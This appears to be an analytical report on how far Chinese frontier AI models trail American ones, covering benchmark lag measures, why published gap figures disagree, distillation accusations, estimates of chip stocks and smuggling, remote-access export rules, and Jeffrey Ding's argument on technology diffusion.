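The lag also depends on the one-point tolerance. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 146.11 in November 2025, 0.95 points below o3. China therefore caught up with o3 on 6 November if we apply the tolerance, but on 27 January, almost three months later, if we don't. Epoch AI's four-month average lag for open-weight models similarly relies on a lenient rule, which counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. If the open-weight model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag is six months.

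The more recent figures are close to the long-run average. Ahmed reported in late November 2026 that Epoch AI put the gap between GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, and Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months. *China's AI runs on American chips*, a December podcast episode from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gave a figure of six and a half months. China's models have improved greatly since 2023, but the time gap between the two countries' frontier models has changed much less.

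### Looking backward and looking forward

All of these lags are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two can differ greatly, though people often treat them as the same number.

When GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with a score of 150, the best Chinese model was still Alibaba's Qwen3, whose backward-looking lag that day was 3.7 to 4.2 months. The first Chinese model to reach 150 was Z.ai's GLM-5.1, on 7 April 2026, so the forward-looking lag was 8.0 months, about twice as long. American companies had taken about four months to get from Qwen3's level to GPT-5's, while Chinese companies took more than eight.

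If progress were smooth, the forward-looking lag today would equal the backward-looking lag on the day the follower reaches the leader's current level. Today's forward-looking and backward-looking lags are therefore equal only if the lag stays constant. The forward-looking lag is longer than the backward-looking one if the follower is losing ground, and shorter if it is gaining.

Forward-looking lags for past models can be looked up. The table lists every American model that set a new record on Epoch AI's index between December 2024 and November 2025, along with the first Chinese model to score at least as high.

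| American model | Score | Released | First Chinese model to reach it | Wait in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 142.67 | 17 Dec 2024 | Qwen3 Thinking, 25 Jul 2025 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.63 | 31 Mar 2025 | Qwen3 Thinking, 25 Jul 2025 | 3.8 |
| o3 | 147.06 | 16 Apr 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 Jan 2026 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | 147.51 | 10 Jun 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 Jan 2026 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 7 Aug 2025 | GLM-5.1, 7 Apr 2026 | 8.0 |
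| GPT-5 Pro | 150.29 | 7 Oct 2025 | GLM-5.1, 7 Apr 2026 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.06 | 18 Nov 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max, 19 May 2026 | 6.0 |

The average wait is 6.9 months, almost the same as Epoch AI's average backward-looking lag, as we would expect if the lag has no strong trend. The individual waits vary a lot for reasons that have little to do with national strength. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 came out 16 days apart, yet China took 3.8 months to match Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.4 to match o3. Qwen3 passed Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 0.14 points, far less than the margin of error. If it had scored slightly lower, the wait would have been six months, until DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp at the end of September.

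A forward-looking lag for today's leading model has to be a forecast. In July 2026, scaling01 fitted a trend line to Chinese models and extended it to 161, an estimated score for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched that April. The line reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after the launch. The same kind of fit gave a backward-looking lag of only 6.1 months. With uncertainty in the Chinese trend alone, the date could fall anywhere from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027, about 9 to 14 months after the launch.

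Such a forecast also assumes that Chinese developers will keep improving at their past rate. Whether they do depends on how many chips and researchers they have and how much AI speeds up their work. The backward-looking lag doesn't require these assumptions, so analysts quote it far more often. But anyone who wants to know how long a lead will last, such as an American company considering a slowdown, needs the forward-looking lag.

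## Why do measurements of the same distance disagree?

Publications in 2026 put China's best models anywhere from nearly level with America's to more than a quarter behind. Stanford HAI wrote in its April report that the distance between the two countries' top models had "closed almost completely", and CIW called the gap "effectively closed", citing a difference of 2.7%. In October, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference at 3%, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. A month later, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gave the best American model 65 points on the firm's index. Ahmed reports that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points, which is 28% lower.

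The arithmetic behind each figure is correct. They disagree because the testers used different scales and tasks, and ran the models in different ways.

### Percentages on different scales

The 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings on a chess-style scale like CAISI's. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, then the best Chinese model, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of 1,464.

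That percentage means very little because the scale has an arbitrary zero, like the Celsius scale (20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C). Only the differences between ratings matter. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, its predictions would not change, but the percentage gap would become 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000 points, the gap would be 8.4%.

The 39 points do have a meaning. The share of votes that the higher-rated model should win is:

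1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39 ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.56

Voters should therefore prefer the American model in about 56% of direct comparisons and the Chinese one in 44%.

Arena's ratings change very little as models improve, so a 56% win rate can be a larger lead than it sounds. In *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), the Chinese technology news site IT之家 lists the ratings for mid-October. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 1,525 points, 37 more than the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, which had 1,488. Claude Opus 4.6, the leader in March, was still tied for third with 1,504, so seven months of new releases had raised the top rating by only about 20 points.

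On Arena's scale, the gap between the countries is larger than seven months of progress at the frontier. Kimi K3 had still not reached the rating of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, so by Arena's ratings China was at least eight months behind. Users vote for the answer they prefer, and those asking everyday questions may find both answers good and choose the one with the nicer style. That would explain why a lag of eight months or more appears as a gap of 2.7%.

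The 3% comes from LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles that testers score out of 100. ABC Color's *China redujo "drásticamente" la ventaja de EE.UU. en IA* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the leader with 83.4 points. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1. A percentage makes more sense on this scale because it has a real zero, but the same gap can be given as different percentages. DeepSeek's score was 3% lower than Claude's, and it lost 14% more points (18.9 against 16.6).

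Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst, also reported that the gap had been 15% early in the year and 9% in May. That trend is better evidence of catching up than the latest figure of 3% alone, but the 3% depends on one model that did unusually well. Lea warned that such rankings shift, and only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese. On Artificial Analysis' index in late October, a later version of V4.1 Flash scored 32, against 58 for the leader.

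### Tests that are too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the maximum, so it no longer separates them. CAISI's July 2026 evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, included several saturated benchmarks. The table compares GLM-5.2's scores with those of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest American model on most of the evaluation's tests.

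| Benchmark | Subject | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | American lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 97.8% | 95.0% | −2.8 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 98.6% | 99.5% | 0.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 91.4% | 92.9% | 1.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 95.5% | 97.7% | 2.2 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74.5% | 83.0% | 8.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 75.3% | 89.6% | 14.3 |
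| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 39.3% | 65.6% | 26.3 |
| ExploitBench | Hacking | 21.4% | 57.2% | 35.8 |
| PortBench | Software | 41.7% | 80.1% | 38.4 |

OTIS-AIME-2025 has 30 questions, so a lead of 0.9 points is about a quarter of one question. The two models are on average half a point apart on the four easiest benchmarks, but the American model scores twice as high on the three hardest. Someone could accurately cite the mathematics results to show that China had caught up, or PortBench to show that it hadn't.

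Easy tests distort CAISI's overall result less, because it is calculated with item response theory, which accounts for each task's difficulty. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

Published tests can also be contaminated, meaning that a model has trained on their questions. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on the unpublished PortBench, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

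### Revised tests and different settings

Testing firms replace benchmarks as models outgrow them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 14 tests the firm has retired, including GPQA-Diamond, which CAISI still uses. Each replacement can change the measured gap between two models even when neither has changed.

On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved its index from version 4.3 to version 5, adding two benchmarks, upgrading three and dropping three. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was three points behind the best closed model on the old version and 12 points behind on the new one.

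Some of that change comes from removing easy questions. For one of the new tests, the firm kept 40 of 70 physics problems and dropped the 30 that seven frontier models had all solved in every attempt. If a weaker model also solves those 30, removing them multiplies its deficit in percentage points by 70 ÷ 40, or 1.75. The harder test is better at separating strong models, but its scores cannot be compared with the old ones.

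By November the gap between the best American model and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 18 points. The headline figures put China 15 points further behind than about a month earlier, but nine of those points came from the new version of the index. The other six came mostly from Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.2, which raised the top score from 58 to 65 while Kimi's rose from 46 to 47. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) had put the gap at six points in April, but it used an earlier version of the index, so that figure isn't comparable with the later ones. The firm now publishes a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time.

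The measured gap also depended on the definition of "open-weight." Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. The best models that anyone could download were 26 points behind the leader.

Scores also depend on how long a model is allowed to work on each question. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference is larger than the gap between the two countries. Testers usually compare models at their highest settings, which shows what the models can do, but a company paying for millions of tasks may use a lower setting.

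### One model, several distances

Kimi K3 came third on Artificial Analysis' index in July 2026. A week later, the British and American test institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found that the model was well behind the leading American models at hacking.

In one of the tests, ExploitBench, a model tries to build attacks that use 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The most serious result is an attack that lets the hacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never managed this, while the strongest American models did so on 20 flaws on average. The institutes also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It finished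 the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models finished in six and seven.

These results were preliminary. The institutes calculated Kimi K3's overall hacking score from ExploitBench alone, so the score has a wider margin of error than those of other models. Hacking is also not always the weakest area for Chinese models. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model at hacking but lagged by six months overall.

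In some other subjects Kimi K3 was at the front. scaling01 notes that it was ahead of every other model at building attractive web pages and about level with Anthropic's Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

The overall lag depends on the mix of tests. scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was about 1.5 months behind on Artificial Analysis' index and between 4.4 and 6.1 months behind on Epoch AI's. At the time, 58% of Artificial Analysis' index consisted of tests of short coding problems and of agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves), the same kinds of work that Moonshot's list of benchmarks emphasised. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3, none on hacking, biology or chemistry.

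Epoch AI's own estimate of six to seven months, for Z.ai's later GLM 5.3, is more reliable than scaling01's estimate for Kimi K3. The blogger had to calculate Kimi K3's score from preliminary results, and the score's error range, 153.9 to 158.2, covers almost four months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. The 1.5-month estimate is still useful to someone choosing a model for office work or routine programming.

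### Models that outsiders cannot test

All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Tang Jie, co-founder and chief scientist of Z.ai, said that the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies had many such models (eWeek, *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race*, 2026). Chinese companies had published many of their best systems. Tang had little commercial reason to suggest that the gap was widening, since his company had listed its shares in Hong Kong that month.

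The history of Mythos Preview gives an idea of how long a delay can be. Anthropic's staff had a version of it by 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, and selected organisations got access on 7 April. The public had to wait until 9 June for Fable 5, a model of about the same strength. Anyone who judged by public releases would have dated America's arrival at that level about 15 weeks late. (The February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic later launched.)

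A delay like this makes the published lag shorter than the true lag, but it does not show that the lag is growing. If American companies held every model back for three months and Chinese companies released theirs at once, the true lag would always be three months longer than the published one. Tang's claim requires the delay to have lengthened. Growing concern about the dangers of the strongest models may have lengthened it, but nobody outside the companies has the dates needed to check.

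Some models also come in a version with restricted access. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and is open to paying customers, while organisations must apply for Mythos. When CAISI and its British counterpart measure hacking ability, they switch off the extra safeguards on American models, so the scores show what the models can do but overstate what an ordinary customer can get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a criminal choosing between publicly available models, the American lead may be much smaller than the measured one.

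Governments could also have secret systems. Qian describes a worry among Americans that China has some hidden advantage that benchmarks do not capture. Public tests cannot rule this out for either country. The best available check is to look for large data centres, because a secret frontier model would still need a great deal of compute to train and such sites are hard to hide.

### Distillation

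Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is legal, and companies often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It complicates comparisons between countries when a company in the trailing country distils the leader's models, because its scores then partly reflect the leader's work.

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling US companies' AI models on an industrial scale. In their warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it significantly shortens development. They also say that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

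AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said distillation is common, including among American companies. The ministry is right about American companies. Moon's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026) notes that Elon Musk has admitted that his company xAI used the output of OpenAI's models. Moonshot had already denied in July that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance, and credited changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

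There is good evidence of distillation. Anthropic says it linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation campaigns. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found that the practice had spread from research into industry, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The agencies were less careful with details. They say DeepSeek gathered training data from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

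It is harder to establish how much distillation helps. Fable 5 came out only 37 days before Kimi K3, so its answers could have affected only the last stages of Kimi K3's training. That fits Kyle Chan's comment to VOA that he expects measures against distillation to slow the smaller updates between flagship models, because distilled data is most useful in post-training, which refines a model's skills. The large pretraining runs that give a flagship model its basic abilities depend on compute. Moonshot and the agencies could therefore both be right, Moonshot about its architecture and the agencies about its use of Claude's answers.

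Distillation also passes on skills unevenly, since it can transfer chosen skills to a smaller model but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. A company that distilled mostly programming data would have a model close to the frontier at coding and further behind elsewhere. Kimi K3's results look somewhat like this, though a decision to concentrate on coding would produce the same pattern even without distillation.

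*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) summarises an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the American lead is about 6.5 months and would be about 13 months without distillation. The institute gets the longer figure by calculating the lead that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in training compute should produce, and it attributes the difference to distillation. This is a weak basis for a precise number, because better algorithms or an overestimate of America's compute advantage could also explain why the observed lead is shorter than predicted.

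Whether to subtract the effect of distillation depends on what the comparison is for. A company worried about hackers using a Chinese model should count all the model's abilities, wherever they came from. Someone deciding whether American companies can safely slow down needs to know how fast China would advance with weaker American models to learn from. For that decision, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes distillation, smuggled chips and help from American models in doing research. If American companies slowed down, the derived part would probably grow more slowly too, so we cannot tell from today's lag how quickly China would catch up.

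### Can an American agency judge fairly?

The US government, which runs CAISI, has restricted chip exports to China and accused Chinese companies of copying. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". The article contrasts CAISI's finding in May that the gap was widening with Artificial Analysis' index, which showed the gap staying roughly constant.

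CAISI has taken several steps that make it harder to bias its results. It fixed its benchmarks in advance for the DeepSeek evaluation. For GLM-5.2, it used Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced two of the company's reported scores to check that its copy of the model worked properly. It also used Z.ai's prompt for the mathematics tests. Scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt, so a hostile tester could have made the model look worse by leaving it out. CAISI publishes its statistical method and its scores on each benchmark, so outsiders can recalculate the averages with other weights.

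CAISI has also reported findings that favour China, including that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world when it came out. Outsiders still have to take some of its work on trust. They can't run PortBench, the test with the largest gap, because CAISI keeps it private to prevent contamination.

The best check is whether testers with other interests get similar results. Epoch AI's recent estimate of six to seven months is close to CAISI's six months for GLM-5.2. In May, The Decoder cited the steady gap measured by Artificial Analysis against CAISI. In October, Artificial Analysis found a much wider gap after it moved most of its index to tests with private questions or answers. That does not settle whether the gap was widening in the spring, but it suggests that CAISI found larger gaps mainly because its tests were harder and unpublished, and that anyone running those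 tests would have found them too.

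## How much computing power does each country have, and what does it predict?

Analysts count a country's computing power mainly to predict what its developers will be able to build next, while model tests show what they can build today. Nobody publishes a full list of any country's AI chips, so the totals are estimates from company accounts, trade records and satellite images.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, defines an H100 equivalent as a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100. By this measure, Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, counts as about half an H100. The measure doesn't account for memory, the links between chips or software quality, so it probably overstates how well Huawei's chips perform. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, could not complete a run even with help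 from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

### Counting the chips

Estimates of computing power can start from chip sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes a sales total based on earnings reports, company statements, and estimates by analysts and journalists. This method works fairly well for the whole world, but a chipmaker's accounts seldom show in which country buyers install the chips.

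Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and estimates of domestic production to calculate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the data. China received 18% of the chips by number, so counting chips instead of computing power would make its share look nearly twice as large.

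Customs figures are only as accurate as traders' declarations. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Analysts can also study individual data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's analysts worked out when each building opened by checking satellite images for finished structures, parked cars and the coloured traces left by spinning fans. They estimated the site's electrical power partly from its cooling equipment, and its compute from that power and the chips they believe are inside. Their estimates were 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100 equivalents, about 7% of the compute at the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

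Cooling towers don't show which chips a site uses, so a wrong guess about the chips would make the compute estimate wrong too. The method also covers only sites that somebody has found, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese data centres as lower bounds. The 7% figure compares two sites, and China could have more compute than it suggests, spread over many smaller sites.

### Smuggled chips

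Smuggling is one of the largest unknowns in China's total computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025. The central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute at the time, and the top of the range would be more than half.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. First, it added up the cases alleged in indictments and news reports, which total nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the number of chips each sells, and added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year.

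| Estimate of chips smuggled through 2025 | Central figure (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, export side | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, dealers in China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |

The figures agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Some chips probably appear on both the export side and the Chinese side, and both Epoch AI and ChinaTalk drew on an earlier model from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank.

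Two cases account for about 250,000 of the nearly 300,000 allegedly smuggled chips. In one, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may be in China or somewhere else. The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling investigators detect. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible, and the export-side total is eight times as large at 10% as at 80%.

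Direct records are more reliable but cover very little. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. These purchases are good evidence that banned chips reach Chinese users, but they are almost no help in estimating how many.

### Huawei's output

China could rely less on foreign chips if its own companies made enough. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. That puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% within Epoch AI's uncertainty range. These figures don't show the gap between countries, because other Chinese firms, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, also make AI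 chips, and Nvidia sells to many countries.

Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Only about 240,000 of its 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. The others will use slower memory, smuggled parts or a foreign stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out this year. About a fifth of the advanced memory from CXMT, China's leading producer, is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

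If Huawei can use only Chinese memory, Epoch AI expects its output to be around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, measured by arithmetic speed. Memory bandwidth is a fairer measure for some of the work of running models, and by that measure Huawei's share in 2028 rises to 3.2%. Huawei may also do better than forecast. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews, reports that Huawei has moved up the release of its next training chip by nine months, to early 2027.

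### Where chips are and who uses them

A chip can be located in one country, owned by a company from a second and used by a company from a third. Epoch AI's 72% figure is based on where chips are located. Its ownership figure is about 71%, the share of the world's AI compute held by five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). The two figures are close by coincidence, since those companies also have data centres abroad and other companies own chips in America. Neither figure measures who uses the chips. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026).

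The difference matters a lot for China because its companies rent many chips abroad. The Institute for Progress estimates, according to ServerNews, that China has access to 4.6 million H100 equivalents, including about 1 million rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* says that rented chips are about a fifth of China's compute and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. It puts that third at 1.2 million, which implies a total of about 6 million or more. The two totals differ by at least 30%, though they were published within about two months of each other.

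Most of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in Johor, Malaysia. Counting by location credits those chips to Malaysia, even though Chinese companies probably use them. The 10% figure therefore understates the compute available to Chinese developers.

Renting advanced chips abroad was mostly legal for Chinese companies until November 2026. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that American export rules covered shipments of chips, and that the government had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it gives a company with a Chinese parent more than a set amount of compute, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to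 Advanced Computing* (2026). ChinaTalk estimates that amount at roughly 760 H100s. Some existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA.

The rule will probably stop only some of the renting. It exempts compute used solely for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos to show. The company that runs the two largest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If officials interpret the exemption broadly, much of that compute could stay available. In ChinaTalk's model, every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay in China's frontier compute by the end of 2028.

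### Does compute predict capability?

Many Chinese developers have about a tenth of the compute of their American rivals, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American labs have sixteen times the compute of the top Chinese labs, even counting the chips that the Chinese labs rent abroad. Yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average.

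ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. A lead in months should therefore depend on how many doublings separate the leader's compute from the follower's. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so the 13-month lead that the institute predicts works out to 3.25 months per doubling. At that rate, the observed 6.5-month lead corresponds to two doublings, or a fourfold advantage. Chinese labs are doing about as well as we would expect if they had four times as much compute as they seem to have.

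Measurement errors could explain some of this discrepancy. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead to account for models that companies have not yet released. The resulting lead of 8.5 months would match a sixfold advantage, leaving a factor of about 2.6 unexplained. Smuggling at the top of Epoch AI's range would make China's compute about 1.5 times the central estimate. If both corrections are right, and the leading labs received the extra smuggled chips in proportion to their share of China's compute, the unexplained factor is less than two.

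The rest could come from Chinese developers using their chips more efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess. A shortage of chips encourages labs to use them efficiently, but Epoch AI doubts that it makes Chinese labs better at finding new methods. American labs can run more experiments and probably have the best researchers. They can also copy any method that Chinese labs publish, in which case both sides become more efficient and the gap stays the same.

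Imitation helps the follower more. After o1 came out, several labs built similar models within months, some with several times less compute. According to ChinaTalk, specialised training data also gets much cheaper a few months after the leading labs buy it. Copying still takes time, because the follower has to work out what the leader did and then train a new model while the leader keeps making progress.

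Distillation may matter more than either. Epoch AI thinks it could cut the compute needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold. That could explain most of the missing factor of four, but the evidence is patchy. Distilling R1 into smaller models cut the pretraining compute needed severalfold on a science benchmark and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics one. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs have stayed close only through talent, loopholes in the export controls and distillation. It competes with those labs, but its list is broadly consistent with Epoch AI's analysis.

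Companies need months to install new chips and train models on them, so the rise in America's share of computing power to 78% this year may not affect the lag until 2027 or later. A chip shortage can also hurt a company's service before it hurts its scores on capability benchmarks, which don't measure how many customers the company can serve. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that users of Moonshot's Kimi K2 complained in 2025 that it was extremely slow.

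### How to tell the explanations apart

American companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time as the government restricted rented compute. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. If distillation is the main reason the lag is short, smaller updates to Chinese models should slow within months, even at companies that rent few chips abroad. If compute matters most, flagship models should be delayed, most of all at Moonshot and Alibaba, which an analyst told VOA rely more heavily on overseas data centres. If Chinese developers have stayed close mainly through their own efficiency, neither change should make much difference.

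Reuters reported in late November that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due that month, was behind schedule, and one source said the new rule could push it into 2027. This early sign is hard to interpret because a model due in November should have finished most of its training before the rule took effect, so something else may have caused at least the first part of the delay. Better evidence would come from companies publishing how much compute they used, or from experiments that train the same model with and without a stronger model's outputs and compare the two versions on unpublished tests.

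### Would more electricity decide the race?

Data centres use a lot of power, so some commentators expect China's larger electricity supply to determine which country leads in AI. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that China has less electricity per person than America does. Neither argument is conclusive, because a country can direct power to data centres if it wants to.

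The Horinger figures allow a rough check of her main argument, that China is short of chips rather than power. At 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100 equivalents, all of Huawei's 2026 chip output would need less than 2 gigawatts. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects the United States to have 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by the end of the year. Chips are scarce in America too. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) says chip production is limiting how fast companies can add compute.

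Electricity could matter more if China's chip production grows quickly. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. Running them at Horinger's efficiency would take 25 to 38 gigawatts, and a country with plenty of power could use less efficient chips. Even in this scenario, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

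## Can a country trail in building models and still lead in using them?

Using a frontier model takes far less compute than building one, and people in most countries can pay for an American model over the internet or download a Chinese one. The United Arab Emirates, which has no frontier model, comes first in Microsoft's ranking of AI use. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that wide use of a technology matters more to a country's long-term strength than being first to develop it.

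### Ding's argument

Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, argued that comparisons of countries' technology should give more weight to diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors into ordinary use. He developed the idea in a book published the same year, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. The argument runs as follows:

1. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, keeps improving, has uses in most industries and makes other inventions more useful.
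2. It raises a country's productivity when firms in many industries use it, which usually takes decades.
3. Some countries spread technology much better than others, and the inventor is not always the best at it.
4. Research spending, papers and patents measure invention, so they overstate the prospects of a country that invents well but spreads technology badly. Ding calls this a diffusion deficit.
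5. AI is probably a general-purpose technology and China has a diffusion deficit, so China is less likely to overtake the United States than its research output suggests.

Ding accepts that invention and diffusion often go together, because the inventing country has a head start. He restates his case in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), citing an estimate that over 90% of productivity improvements in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad.

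One of his examples is the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970. It launched the first satellite, trained about twice as many science PhDs as the United States and, by 1970, spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country. Yet a comparison of countries across nine fields of technology ranked it best at pioneering inventions and worst at putting them to use. Soviet productivity growth slowed in the 1970s.

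Ding's other cases come from the industrial revolutions. *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) summarises them in four reviews, followed by his reply. He credits Britain's early lead to its many mechanical and civil engineers and to the associations that connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. In the late 19th century, Germany made celebrated breakthroughs in chemistry, but he argues that the United States pulled ahead because machine tools spread through many of its industries. He gives a similar reason for Japan's later failure to overtake the United States.

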